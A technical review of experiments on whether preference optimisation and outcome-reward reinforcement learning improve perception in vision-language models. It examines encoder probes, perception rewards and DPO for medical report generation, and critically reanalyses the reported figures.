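In a second test, a small classifier identified the kind of object each image patch belonged to, which requires the encoder to preserve location as well as content. All six encoders tested scored higher after DPO than after supervised fine-tuning. The difference was 1.1 points for CLIP, an older and widely used encoder. Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards gave a similar result on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, whose encoder scored 1.9 points higher on ImageNet and 1.8 points higher on the patch test than after supervised fine-tuning.

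These gaps are small but consistent, and neither test used a language model. The two training methods therefore produce encoders of different quality.

### PIVOT

Song and colleagues used this finding to develop a method for improving encoders, called Preference-Instructed Vision Optimization (PIVOT). They attach an encoder to a small language model and train both on about 3 million ordinary examples, then on 20,000 preference pairs. They then detach the encoder, freeze it, and connect it to a new language model, which they train on 737,000 examples. The new language model is not trained on preference pairs, so any benefit from them must come through the encoder.

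PIVOT took 18 hours on eight H100 GPUs, less than 1% of the compute needed to train such an encoder from scratch. The table shows the new model's average score on the 16 benchmarks.

| Vision encoder | Original | Supervised fine-tuning in both stages | DPO in the second stage (PIVOT) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP1, 400 million parameters | 50.9 | 52.2 | 53.2 |
| SigLIP2, 400 million parameters | 52.4 | 54.6 | 55.6 |
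| SigLIP2, 1 billion parameters | 53.9 | 55.4 | 56.7 |

The smaller SigLIP2 encoder with PIVOT beats the original version of the larger one, as the team emphasizes, but supervised fine-tuning alone is enough for that. More than half of each gain comes without any preference pairs, and DPO adds 1.0 to 1.3 points. PIVOT's advantage over the original encoder also depends on keeping the encoder frozen in the new model. It fell from 3.2 points to 0.7 when the team let the new model's training update the encoder.

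Some of the gain may come from the projector rather than the encoder. In the main PIVOT experiments, the new model also keeps the first layer of the old projector. In a test without that layer, the smaller SigLIP2 encoder with PIVOT scored 52.4, the same as the original encoder. The four category scores are also the same numbers, with three in a different order, so this may be the original encoder's result entered in the wrong row. If the result is correct, the improvement depends on the projector layer. The image tokens would still be better, but training the encoder would not be the reason.

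### Learning from pairs or avoiding damage

DPO could outperform supervised fine-tuning either because DPO improved the encoder or because supervised fine-tuning made it worse. Comparing both finished encoders with the encoder as it stood after the first 3 million examples and before the last 20,000 items would settle this. Song and colleagues instead compare the two finished encoders with each other and, for PIVOT, with the encoder before any of this training.

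Their other results suggest that supervised fine-tuning did some damage. On MMLU, a text-only test of general knowledge, the 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 46.8% after DPO and 34.7% after supervised fine-tuning. This 12-point gap is far larger than any of the leads on visual categories above, and better vision cannot explain it. The team suspects an overlap between the training data and MMLU, but both methods used the same items.

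The results with less data support the same conclusion. After only 3,000 items, the model trained with DPO averaged 60.4 on the 16 benchmarks and the one trained with supervised fine-tuning averaged 56.4. With batches of 256, one pass through 3,000 items makes only about 12 updates. A further 17,000 items raised the DPO score by only about half a point. The model probably started near 60, and if so, supervised fine-tuning initially lowered its score. Supervised fine-tuning also used a learning rate five times as high as DPO's. The team explains that the two losses work best at different rates, but a higher rate also moves a model's weights further from their starting values.

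The encoder's ImageNet accuracy rose with the number of training items under DPO but not under supervised fine-tuning. This supports the view that the encoder learns from DPO, since more pairs should have made no difference if DPO had merely left the encoder alone. The result comes from a single combination of encoder and language model. More data also did not help indefinitely, as the DPO model's benchmark average dropped to 54.7 with 150,000 pairs and otherwise unchanged settings.

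### Pairs that differ in one visual detail

*VaPR*, which Wadhawan, Harel-Canada and colleagues published in October 2025, does include scores from before training. The team built 30,000 preference pairs by having GPT-4o make one relevant detail wrong in each correct answer. For example, "four planes" became "six planes", and a cat on its back became a cat on its side. The two answers in a pair differ in length by three tokens on average, compared with 15 to 27 in four earlier data sets, so the model can't easily use length or style to tell them apart.

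The team trained six models on these pairs with DPO, and on the correct answers alone with supervised fine-tuning. The table shows percentage accuracy on CV-Bench, which tests counting, spatial relations and depth, and on MMMU, which has college-level questions in many subjects.

| Model | CV-Bench before | CV-Bench, supervised | CV-Bench, DPO | MMMU before | MMMU, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
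| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 62.1 | 59.5 | 62.9 | 35.4 | 35.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 62.5 | 61.5 | 64.6 | 36.1 | 35.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 66.5 | 54.5 | 69.0 | 38.7 | 39.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 75.7 | 67.4 | 76.3 | 50.7 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 71.5 | 60.5 | 72.7 | 45.7 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.1 | 69.4 | 81.1 | 50.9 | 50.6 |

DPO improved every model on CV-Bench and made almost no difference on MMMU, which fits the idea that the preference pairs taught something visual. But the gains on CV-Bench were modest, averaging 1.4 points over the untrained model. DPO's average lead over supervised fine-tuning was 9.0 points, mostly because supervised fine-tuning lowered the scores. The proportions may differ for Song and colleagues, who used different models and data, but a lead over supervised fine-tuning is evidently a poor measure of what a model has learned.

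*VaPR* reports its largest gains outside vision-centric tests. LLaVA-1.5-7B rose from 64.8 to 76.2 on a set of open-ended questions marked by GPT-4, but such marks also depend on how an answer is written. All six models improved by 0.8 to 3.3 points on NaturalBench, where a model must answer two questions correctly about each of two similar images and scores nothing if it gives the same answers for both. The models also shifted from "yes" towards "no" on this test. The shift was strongest in LLaVA-1.5-13B, which gained the most, so a better-placed threshold for answering "yes" could account for part of the improvement.

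These gains did not require retraining every parameter. The team used low-rank adapters, which leave each original weight matrix $W$ fixed and learn a correction to it:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are narrow matrices whose product has rank at most 128. The benchmark gains therefore still occur with low-rank updates. Scores based on the model's answers cannot show whether the encoder improves under such updates.

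### An encoder followed through training

Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026) come closer to answering that question in *RL Teaches VLMs Where to Attend but Not How to Perceive*, though they used outcome rewards instead of preference pairs. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to play simple games such as Sokoban, in which the player pushes boxes around a grid. They probed the encoder at the start of training and at ten later points for facts about the game image, such as the number of boxes or holes.

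The model became up to 11 percentage points better at answering questions about these images, and probes on the language model's layers also improved. Probes on the encoder did not improve. Their accuracy stayed between 65.6% and 68.9% in one game and between 20.7% and 23.6% in Sokoban. In a card game, it was almost perfect from the start.

This result can be reconciled with Song and colleagues' finding that the encoder was better after reinforcement learning than after supervised fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues compared the trained encoder with the same encoder before training. Both results would follow if reinforcement learning left the encoder about as good as it was and supervised fine-tuning made it worse.

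The flat scores are not conclusive, however. They are evidence only if the encoder was free to change during training. They also varied by about three points from one checkpoint to the next, which could easily hide a two-point gain. And the encoder probes missed information that was present in the encoder's output. In the first game, a probe halfway through the language model was 80.6% accurate before training, and the language model gets all its information about the image from the encoder.

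### Frozen and trainable encoders compared

Running the same preference training twice, once with the encoder frozen and once without, directly tests whether training the encoder matters. In the alt-text experiment by Fu and colleagues, freezing the encoder made little difference under ordinary DPO but mattered more under their method, MCM-DPO, which also contrasts the original image and the accompanying post with altered or unrelated ones. The table gives the overlap with human-written text (ROUGE-L) after MCM-DPO.

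| Stages in which the encoder was trainable | Pinterest | Twitter |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 36.7 | 35.2 |
| Preference training only | 36.5 | 35.4 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.3 | 36.0 |
| Both | 39.5 | 36.3 |

The team recommends leaving the encoder trainable in both stages, but nearly all of the benefit comes from the supervised stage. Unfreezing the encoder during preference training changed the score by between −0.2 and +0.4 points. Human judges preferred the model whose encoder was trained in both stages to the one whose encoder stayed frozen throughout (32% against 11%), but that comparison does not show how much each stage contributed.

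Song and colleagues provide another comparison, though they do not present it as one. They tested a public LLaVA model that beat a supervised version by 3.2 points on text and charts, 1.3 on vision-centric questions and 1.2 on knowledge. Other researchers had trained the model with a reward model and reinforcement learning, using code that freezes the encoder. A model's lead can therefore be largest on text and charts even when its encoder has not changed.

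Freezing the vision encoder may help in reinforcement learning on larger models. *Semi-off-Policy Reinforcement Learning for Vision-Language Slow-Thinking Reasoning* (2025) reports higher average scores with a frozen encoder on two 38-billion-parameter models, and suggests that training on long reasoning interferes with the link between vision and language. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) likewise traces the gains from outcome rewards to the middle and later layers of the language model.

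Outside preference training, results vary with the task. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes earlier comparisons on vision-language models as mixed, but found that training the encoder greatly improved a model that turns images and text into vectors for search. In robot control, *VLM4VLA* (2026) found that freezing the encoder hurt all three models it tested. The largest fell from 46.75 to 25.5 on one benchmark, perhaps because robot scenes differ from the images the encoder had learned from. *MAPS* (2025) found that freezing generally helped robot control, though not on every test. Chest X-rays also differ from everyday photographs, so an encoder might need to change more for them than for Pinterest images, but the robot results conflict on whether such changes help.

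### From ImageNet to a nodule

An encoder can improve on ImageNet without getting better at representing a nodule. ImageNet tests the classification of photographs, which usually depends on a large object. The patch test is more relevant because it requires the right information in the right place, but it also mostly involves ordinary objects and surfaces. The best evidence that PIVOT preserves small details is the score on text and charts, which rose from 46.6 to 53.9 for the smaller SigLIP2 encoder. Of those 7.3 points, DPO added 1.7 over supervised fine-tuning. But this gain may not extend to nodules, which can be faint and blurred, because letters have sharp edges and are common in training images.

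Further training can also make an encoder less useful for medical images, even when the training images are medical. *Lost in the Hype* (2026) placed probes throughout 14 medical models before and after fine-tuning them on three sets of images. In some cases, changes in the shape of the encoder's probe curves suggest that fine-tuning had disrupted its ability to tell the classes apart. This fine-tuning was not preference training.

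### Conditions behind the positive results

The evidence that preference training improves the vision encoder comes from one research team and a narrow set of conditions. All parts of the model were trainable. In the DPO experiments, the encoder had just been trained jointly with a language model on about 3 million examples, and the preference stage was short, with about 20,000 pairs and a low learning rate. The tests used everyday photographs, text and charts, and compared preference training with supervised fine-tuning on the same answers. *VaPR* reports that training on pairs that differ in a visual detail can improve visual answers over the starting model, even with low-rank updates, but only by a point or two.

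These results cast doubt on the strong form of the claim, that preference training cannot improve perception, but do not refute it. The best evidence against it is that ImageNet accuracy rises with more preference pairs. Refuting it would require the encoder's score immediately before preference training, and a second run with the encoder frozen to show how much of the model's improvement depends on changes to the encoder.

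## Rewards for correct answers and rewards for correct perception

Reinforcement learning with outcome rewards uses no preference pairs, but like training that does, it gives each response a single score. That score does not show whether a wrong response began with misreading the image or with faulty reasoning about an image read correctly. Researchers have studied this problem more closely for outcome rewards, partly because puzzles with known solutions let them score perception and reasoning separately.

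### One score for every word

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, and each response $i$ gets a reward $R_i$. Training then computes an advantage for each response:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

Training makes every token of the response more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The correct parts of a failed response therefore become less likely along with the incorrect ones.

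Suppose a model makes five attempts to solve a Sudoku from a picture. Each time, it copies the printed digits as text and then solves the puzzle. The table compares a reward based only on the solution with one that gives half its weight to copying the digits correctly.

| Attempt | Digits copied correctly | Puzzle solved | Advantage, solution only | Advantage, half for the copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
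| 1 | Yes | Yes | +2.0 | +1.6 |
| 2, 3 and 4 | Yes | No | −0.5 each | 0 |
| 5 | No | No | −0.5 | −1.6 |

The solution-only reward gives three of the four correct copies negative advantages. The correct copy is the same text each time, so its advantages can be summed. They total +0.5 with the solution-only reward and +1.6 with the mixed reward, so the solution-only reward favours accurate copying on balance, but weakly.

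### Puzzles that separate reading from solving

Wu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training*, tested this with graph colouring and Sudoku with handwritten digits. In graph colouring, the model sees seven to nine points joined by lines and must colour them with as few colours as possible so that no two joined points match. In both puzzles, the model first wrote down what it saw (the list of lines or the grid) and then reasoned to a solution.

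The team scored perception as correct only if the model's written copy matched the true one exactly. To score reasoning separately, they gave the model the true copy and had it continue. The perception score still depends on what the model writes, so it cannot separate recognition errors from decision errors. But bias and caution have little effect on copying a digit, so this score measures perception better than most answers do.

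Before training, Qwen3-VL-2B and InternVL3.5-2B scored close to zero on both perception and reasoning. Supervised fine-tuning on 2,000 Sudoku examples raised reasoning scores by 43.6 points for Qwen and 44.8 for InternVL, but perception scores by only 9.8 and 0.2. Reinforcement learning, which started from partly fine-tuned models, also improved reasoning more than perception for both models on both puzzles.

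### Why reweighting helped only supervised fine-tuning

The copy makes up only 2.2% to 2.5% of the tokens in the fine-tuning examples, because the solutions contain long passages of checking and correction. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning averages the loss over all tokens, so perception gets little weight. Wu and colleagues therefore averaged the two parts separately and set their weights directly:

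$$L_\lambda = \lambda\,\frac{L_p}{|p|} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{L_r}{|r|}$$

Here $L_p$ and $L_r$ are the losses on the copy and the solution, which have lengths $|p|$ and $|r|$. The best value of $\lambda$ raised the share of correct final answers from 9.8% to 21.0% for Qwen on graph colouring, and from 0.8% to 14.6% for InternVL on Sudoku. Setting the weights automatically from the size of the two gradients brought the InternVL figure to 19.0%. Very high values of $\lambda$ improved perception further but left too little training for reasoning.

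The same change worsened the results of reinforcement learning. On graph colouring, Qwen's perception score was 22.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning, 15.4% with $\lambda = 0.1$ and 2.2% with $\lambda = 0.5$. The share of correct final answers fell from 18.8% to 13.2% with $\lambda = 0.5$.

Extra weight on the copy has different effects in the two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, each token of the copy has a known correct value, so more weight pushes the model harder towards it. In reinforcement learning, the copy's advantage comes from the final answer, so more weight also amplifies misdirected updates, like those that made three correct copies less likely in the Sudoku example.

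The size of the updates may also have contributed. When the copy is 2.2% of the response, $\lambda = 0.5$ multiplies the advantage of each of its tokens by about 23. Supervised fine-tuning tolerated a similar increase, but reinforcement learning is less stable. The experiment does not separate the effect of large updates from the effect of misdirected ones.

### How closely the reward follows perception

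Wu and colleagues sampled 2,500 responses for each combination of model and puzzle. The outcome reward had a correlation of 0.65 to 1.00 with correct reasoning but only 0.34 to 0.43 with correct perception. They conclude that the reward mostly teaches reasoning because its correlation with reasoning is stronger.

This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. Reasoning counted as correct in this test if it solved the puzzle as the model had copied it, even if the copy was wrong. But a Sudoku with a misread digit often has no solution, so the reasoning can rarely be correct unless the copy is too. "Correct reasoning" then means almost the same as "correct answer", and a correlation near 1.00 is little evidence of what the model learns from the reward.

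The low correlation with perception also depends on how well the model reasons. Suppose the model copies a puzzle correctly with probability $P$, solves a correctly copied puzzle with probability $R$, and never gets the right answer from a wrong copy. The correlation between the reward and correct perception is then

$$\sqrt{\frac{R\,(1-P)}{1-PR}}$$

For $P = 0.6$ and $R = 0.3$, the correlation is 0.38, within the range the team measured. If $R$ rises to 0.9, the correlation rises to 0.88. Outcome rewards are therefore a poor signal for perception mainly when the model often reads an image correctly and then reasons badly. Both models in the experiment have only about 2 billion parameters, and a model that reasons better would get a clearer signal about perception from the same reward.

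### Adding a reward for perception

A direct test of the explanation is to reward perception as well. Wu and colleagues replaced the outcome reward with

$$R_\alpha = \alpha\, a_p + (1-\alpha)\, a$$

where $a_p$ is 1 if the copy is exactly right and $a$ is 1 if the final answer is right. The table gives the percentage of correct final answers, with the best of four values of $\alpha$ in the last column.

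| Model and puzzle | Before reinforcement learning | Outcome reward | With perception reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, graph colouring | 10.2 | 18.8 | 22.4 |
| InternVL, graph colouring | 15.8 | 20.6 | 22.6 |
| Qwen, Sudoku | 18.4 | 50.6 | 56.6 |
| InternVL, Sudoku | 14.6 | 40.2 | 38.6 |

The perception reward helped in three cases out of four, by up to 6.0 points. That maximum is probably somewhat inflated by chance. Five repeats of Sudoku training with $\alpha = 0.8$ averaged 54.7, with a standard deviation of 2.0, which is about 4 points above the single run with an outcome reward.

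After 100 updates on graph colouring, Qwen scored 25.4% on perception with a perfectly accurate perception reward, compared with 22.6% with the outcome reward, and 30.0% on reasoning, compared with 31.0%. Even with the perception reward, 74.6% of the copies contained a mistake, so credit assignment was apparently not the only obstacle.

Outside such puzzles, the true copy is rarely available, and developers need a substitute. The team compared several substitutes with true perception accuracy.

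| Substitute reward | Correlation with correct perception |
|---|---|
| Similarity of text and image according to CLIP | 0.00 to 0.08 |
| Model solves the puzzle once from its own copy, without the image | 0.32 to 0.47 |
| The same, averaged over four tries | 0.66 to 0.71 |
| Agreement with a copy made by Google's Gemini 3 Flash | 0.72 to 0.96 |

CLIP, which scores how well a text fits an image overall, is almost useless for noticing one missing line. With Gemini's copies as the standard, Qwen's final answers on graph colouring improved from 18.8% to 21.0%, or 11 more graphs out of 500, which could be due to chance. The ranking of the substitutes is better supported. Of the two that the team used in training, the one with the higher correlation also produced the larger perception gain.

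For ordinary images, the team used a larger Qwen model to check whether each written description was accurate and sufficient to answer the question. Adding the result of this check to the reward raised accuracy from 27.4% to 28.7% on visual mathematics problems and from 24.2% to 25.1% on MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU. The score on HallusionBench did not change.

### Before and after reinforcement learning in public models

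*What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* looks for the same imbalance in models that other teams had trained. It compares three public recipes, all of which start from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, apply supervised fine-tuning and then use outcome rewards. It replaces the usual single accuracy figure with three scores:

- **Vision:** the share of general questions that the model answers correctly with the image and incorrectly with a black one.
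- **Linking vision to reasoning:** the share of visual mathematics questions that it answers correctly both from the image and from a written description shown with a black image.
- **Reasoning:** the share of text-only mathematics problems that it solves.

The table shows each score before and after reinforcement learning.

| Recipe | Vision | Linking | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | 47 → 42 | 55 → 61 | 78 → 78 |
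| MMR1 | 44 → 50 | 46 → 54 | 60 → 62 |
| ReVisual-R1 | 40 → 35 | 56 → 59 | 81 → 88 |

The vision score fell in two recipes and rose in one, while the linking score rose in all three. The vision score can fall just because a model gets better at guessing without the image, so a lower score does not necessarily mean that the model sees less. For example, if a model answers 80% of questions correctly with the image, and 33% both with and without it, its score is 47. If these figures rise to 82% and 40%, the score falls to 42, although the model now answers more questions correctly with the image.

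The linking score has the opposite problem, since a model that improves only at mathematics will tend to do better from both the image and the description. All the scores are whole numbers, which suggests tests of about 100 questions each. If so, changes of 5 or 6 points could be due to chance.

In the "Frankenstein-style" part of the study, the team examined where in the language model reinforcement learning makes its changes. They divided the model's 28 layers into early, middle and late blocks and built hybrids from the versions before and after reinforcement learning. Using the middle and late blocks from the trained version raised the linking score by 4, 5 and 3 points in the three recipes and the reasoning score by 3, 1 and 4. The vision score changed by −5, −7 and +2. The team concludes that reinforcement learning mainly refines the middle and late layers.

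Other hybrids make this less clear. The early and middle blocks together, without the late one, raised the linking score by 8, 4 and 2 points, slightly more on average. In MMR1, the early block alone raised reasoning by 19 points.

The team also repeated the reinforcement learning of OpenMMReasoner with one block frozen at a time.

| Frozen block | Vision | Linking | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
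| Before reinforcement learning | 34 | 21 | 26 |
| None | 33 | 29 | 34 |
| Early | 35 | 31 | 36 |
| Middle | 25 | 29 | 38 |
| Late | 30 | 27 | 34 |

Most of the improvement survives when the late block is frozen, although the study says the gains disappear. In the table, linking drops by 2 points and reasoning doesn't change. Freezing the middle block has the largest effect, an 8-point drop in vision. The scores also don't match those in the first table, where the same starting model reached 78 on reasoning instead of 26. A shorter limit on response length may be the reason.

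Across the recipes, the model's reasoning tokens consistently attended more to the image tokens after reinforcement learning, mainly in the middle and late layers. This would fit a model that makes more use of visual evidence it already had, which counts as correcting decision errors. However, attention alone is weak support for that interpretation, and the study did not probe whether the visual evidence was present before training.

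### Three ways to train perception more directly

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Seeing to Thinking*, keep the outcome reward but change the questions. They took 15,000 photographs with detailed captions and had a language model write questions about small details and positions. They kept a question only if the model being tested got it wrong from the image and right from the caption. Because the model can answer from the caption, its error is unlikely to come from a lack of knowledge or reasoning ability. The questions also require no long reasoning, so rewarding the final answer in effect rewards perception. The model trains first on these questions, then on text-only mathematics, then on visual reasoning.

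Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, check perception while the model reasons. GPT-5 classed 55% of the wrong answers they analyzed from the model Vision-R1 as perception errors and 33% as errors of logic. The team then stopped the model's reasoning at several earlier points and made it answer at once. For most of the perception errors, at least one of these earlier answers was correct. Because the model had several chances to guess, this overstates how often it had actually worked out the right answer. But some of the errors apparently occurred because the model lost track of the image during long reasoning. Showing it the image again at intervals raised accuracy by about 1.5 points.

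Their training method, VAPO, uses 20 short claims about each image, half true and half false, written by GPT-5 without knowledge of the question. The software cuts the model's reasoning at 20 random points, adds a claim at each and asks whether it is true. The reward is

$$R = R_{\text{acc}} + R_{\text{format}} + 0.1 \cdot \mathbf{1}[R_{\text{acc}} = 1] \cdot R_{\text{perc}}$$

where $R_{\text{perc}}$ is the share of claims judged correctly, with more weight on later points. A model that always says "true" gets only about half of them right. The indicator $\mathbf{1}[R_{\text{acc}} = 1]$ means that the perception reward counts only when the final answer is correct. Tian and colleagues include this condition so that the model cannot collect the reward with trivially short reasoning. It also means that a response which reads the image correctly and then reasons badly still gets no credit for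 perception, so the gap in the Sudoku example remains.

*Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents VEP-RL, a method that needs no perception labels. The model answers each question eight times, and VEP-RL traces attention from each final answer through the reasoning to the image tokens. It then averages the attention each image token receives, separately for correct and incorrect responses. Tokens that receive more attention in correct responses than in incorrect ones are likely to matter for the answer.

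To test this, the team replaced the top 10% of these image tokens with an average of the image's tokens. Accuracy fell by 20 to 28 points on three models, compared with at most 3 points when the team replaced randomly chosen tokens. During training, each response's weight changes by up to 10%, depending on how closely its attention resembles the correct group's. Words that depend most on the selected image tokens also get slightly more weight than other words.

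VEP-RL applies its guidance only when at least two of the eight responses in a group are correct and at least two are wrong, which was true of 18% to 28% of the groups in training. The method can reinforce successful ways of using an image, but when the model always fails, there are no correct responses to contrast with the wrong ones. Preference pairs drawn from a model's own answers have the same limitation.

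### How much of the gain is perception

All three methods improve benchmark scores, but the evidence for better perception is weaker. Wu, Chen and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 look for perception errors in Qwen3-VL-8B's answers to 3,044 visual mathematics questions. It found 857 before training, 805 after training on all the data mixed together and 781 after training in stages. The team checked 40 of its judgements by hand and agreed with 33.

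The advantage of staged over mixed training is thus 24 errors, or about 3%. It may also be due to the vision encoder, which was trainable in the staged version and frozen in the mixed one. Average accuracy on four perception benchmarks rose from 79.2% to 79.7% with mixed training and to 80.4% with staged training. On POPE, one of the four, the staged model scored 87.9%, slightly below the original model's 88.1%.

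Comparing versions of staged training avoids the difference in the encoder. Replacing the reinforcement learning in the perception stage with supervised fine-tuning on captions lowered the perception average by 1.2 points for Qwen3-VL-8B and about 1.5 points for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The order of the stages also mattered, with Qwen2.5-VL-7B averaging 77.2% on perception when visual reasoning came last and 74.2% when the stages ran in reverse.

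For VAPO, Tian and colleagues varied the weight of the perception reward while training on 5,000 examples. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 49.0% without the reward and 52.5% at the weight they chose. Scores rose by 4.3 points on HallusionBench and by 3.9 on MMStar, whose questions require the image. They also rose by 4.7 points on MathVerse, a mathematics test, so the benefit was not limited to tests that require close attention to the image. Adding the claims to the training data as ordinary questions raised the average only to 49.3%, while VAPO reached 51.0% in the same comparison. The timing of the claims therefore seems to matter more than the extra visual data.

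The claims also show what VAPO changed. In the untrained model, accuracy on them fell toward 50%, the level of guessing, as reasoning went on. After training, it stayed near 90%. The untrained model could evidently judge many of the claims early in its reasoning, so part of the improvement comes from continuing to use what it had identified. Training also made the model better at judging claims in general, so its recognition may have improved somewhat too.

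VEP-RL has the most convincing gains in overall accuracy. Xiao and colleagues report an average of 87.9% on 14 benchmarks for Qwen3.5-9B, compared with 84.2% for ordinary GRPO with the same data. Over three training runs, VEP-RL beat DAPO, another standard method, by 2.5 to 3.7 points. These gains are surprisingly large for a method that changes weights by about 10% in fewer than a fifth of the groups. When the team shuffled one of its two kinds of weight, the benefit from that kind disappeared, so it seems to matter which responses and words are reweighted.

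The improvement over GRPO was 2.4 points on vision-centric benchmarks and 4.4 on visual reasoning, so by this measure it was not mainly in perception. But an analysis of 3,000 responses did find fewer perception errors than in the original model, as well as fewer decision errors in which the model described the image correctly and then followed its prior expectations.

### What a preference pair would need

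A preference pair can act as a perception reward only if its label depends on what the model read from the image. Labels based on the final answer often fail this test. In the simple model of Sudoku above, the preferred response always contains a correct copy. The share of rejected responses that also contain one is

$$\frac{P\,(1-R)}{1-PR}$$

With $P = 0.6$ and $R = 0.3$, 51% of the pairs compare two correct readings, so training on them can improve only reasoning. The share rises to 86% as perception improves to $P = 0.9$.

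When both responses in such a pair begin with the same text, that text cancels out of the DPO loss, so DPO, unlike GRPO, does not make a correct reading of the image less likely because of a later mistake. But free descriptions of a photograph rarely match word for word, and any difference between them affects the loss even if both are accurate.

When the copies do differ, they may differ in a single digit, while the solutions differ in hundreds of words, so the model can widen the margin through the solution alone. Developers could prevent this by ending both responses after the description, so that the pair differs only in whether the reading is correct. The pairs in *VaPR*, which differ in one visual detail, come close to this. Each detail used as an error should also be correct for other images about as often as it is wrong, for the same reason that VAPO uses equal numbers of true and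 false claims.

Preference labels need to be checked for perceptual accuracy. Wu, Lin and colleagues found that the correlation between a reward and true perception predicted how much perception improved. Developers could apply the same check to preference data by counting how often the preferred answer describes the image more accurately, using a sample of images whose contents are known. A judge that favours hedged wording would score lower on this check than its general agreement with human preferences would suggest.

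Preference pairs could also train a model on questions where reinforcement learning cannot. If all of a model's attempts are wrong, they all get the same outcome reward and every advantage is zero. A pair can instead take its correct answer from a caption or a human annotator, and the filter in *From Seeing to Thinking* already finds questions whose answer is in the caption but which the model misses in the image. However, correct answers from other sources have worked less well in DPO than the model's own, perhaps because their style distinguishes them from the model's answers. Having the model rewrite the caption's answer in its own words might reduce that problem, but none of these studies compares such pairs with an explicit perception reward.

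## Preference training on medical images

Radiologists' reports often compare a scan with an earlier one. Models trained on these reports make such comparisons even when given a single image, writing sentences such as "There has been interval increase in right-sided opacity." One image cannot support that sentence, so the error is almost entirely one of answer selection. Perceiving the lungs more accurately would not prevent it, but leaving out the comparison corrects it for every patient.

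### References to scans the model never saw

*Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) used DPO to stop a model from referring to earlier exams it had not seen. The team had GPT-4 remove comparisons with earlier exams from 19,806 reports in MIMIC-CXR, a large public collection of chest X-rays. GPT-4 changed "Consolidation has worsened" to "Consolidation is present", and deleted lines with no definite information about the current image, such as "Cardiac size is unchanged". Each training pair used the edited report as the better answer and the original as the worse one. Because many lines were the same in both, the team also tried multiplying the log-probabilities of unchanged lines by a factor γ of 0.5 or 0, which concentrates training on the edits.

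| Training | Lines per report that mention an earlier exam | RadCliQ (lower is better) | Reports with a major error, expert review |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 1.39 | 64% |
| Supervised, on edited reports | 1.28 | 1.01 | 61% |
| DPO, γ = 1 (standard) | 0.42 | 1.34 | 64% |
| DPO, γ = 0.5 | 0.28 | 1.42 | 85% |
| DPO, γ = 0 | 0.39 | 1.36 | 70% |

DPO cut the references by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8. By contrast, supervised fine-tuning on the same edited reports improved RadCliQ, an automatic score designed to match radiologists' judgement of a report, but barely reduced the references. A likely reason is that GPT-4 removed only about 60% of the references, so the edited reports still contained many for supervised fine-tuning to reproduce. They contained fewer than the rejected reports, however, and DPO learns from that difference.

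According to the abstract, training maintained clinical accuracy. That description fits standard DPO better than the γ = 0.5 version, which suppressed the most unwanted sentences. Standard DPO removed most of these sentences and left the rate of major errors unchanged at 64% of 33 reports, as judged by a radiologist or radiology resident. With γ = 0.5, the rate rose to 85%. That is only seven more reports, but RadGraph-F1, which compares the findings in two reports, also fell significantly on the full test set, from 0.20 to 0.17. The γ = 0.5 version therefore probably lost some accuracy, though how much is uncertain.

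### Nine versions of DPO against supervised fine-tuning

Misreading an image is a harder problem than mentioning a scan that isn't there. In *Benchmarking Direct Preference Optimization for Medical Large Vision–Language Models*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested nine versions of DPO on this problem. They used LLaVA-Med and HuatuoGPT-Vision, two medical models with about 7 billion parameters each. They built the preference pairs from 10,000 instructions sampled from each model's training data, and trained another copy of each model on only the correct answers.

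Five of the nine versions contrast only texts. In one of these, Text-Hallu, GPT-4o creates the rejected answer by inserting false statements into the correct one. Two versions keep the text the same and contrast the original image with a noisy copy. The last two, mDPO and a medical method called MMedPO, contrast both texts and images.

On three collections of questions about radiology and pathology images, LLaVA-Med's average accuracy was 38.7% before further training, 41.0% after supervised fine-tuning and 39.0% to 42.0% after DPO. The corresponding figures for HuatuoGPT-Vision were 49.1%, 51.9% and 49.6% to 53.2%. DPO beat supervised fine-tuning in only seven of the 18 comparisons, so most of its gain could have come from extra training on correct answers.

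This comparison is fairer to supervised fine-tuning than most because the team chose the learning rate for each method separately. At ten times the chosen rate, supervised fine-tuning scored 37% on the validation questions instead of 44%, so a poorly chosen rate would have given DPO a large and misleading lead.

To score free text, the team split each reference into single statements and used GPT-4o to check which ones the model's text conveyed (completeness) and which it contradicted. After Text-Hallu training, the completeness of LLaVA-Med's captions rose from 9.1 to 12.2 and their contradiction score fell from 19.6 to 13.9. The completeness of its chest X-ray reports, however, fell from 15.8 to 11.0. Training on noisy images halved contradictions in captions and cut completeness by a tenth, which could happen if the captions were more cautious. Neither score separates false findings from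 missed ones, since a model that misses a nodule and writes "the lungs are clear" also contradicts the reference.

A rehabilitation physician and a medical student then compared the references with 40 captions and 40 chest X-ray reports from each of four versions of LLaVA-Med. The two raters agreed closely on a sample of 30 responses. The table groups the texts by their worst misreading of the image and gives the percentage in each group.

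| Training | Captions: none | Minor | Severe | Reports: none | Minor | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0 | 7.5 | 82.5 | 2.5 | 15.0 | 82.5 |
| Supervised | 0.0 | 15.0 | 85.0 | 5.0 | 17.5 | 77.5 |
| Text-Hallu | 20.0 | 30.0 | 50.0 | 5.0 | 35.0 | 57.5 |
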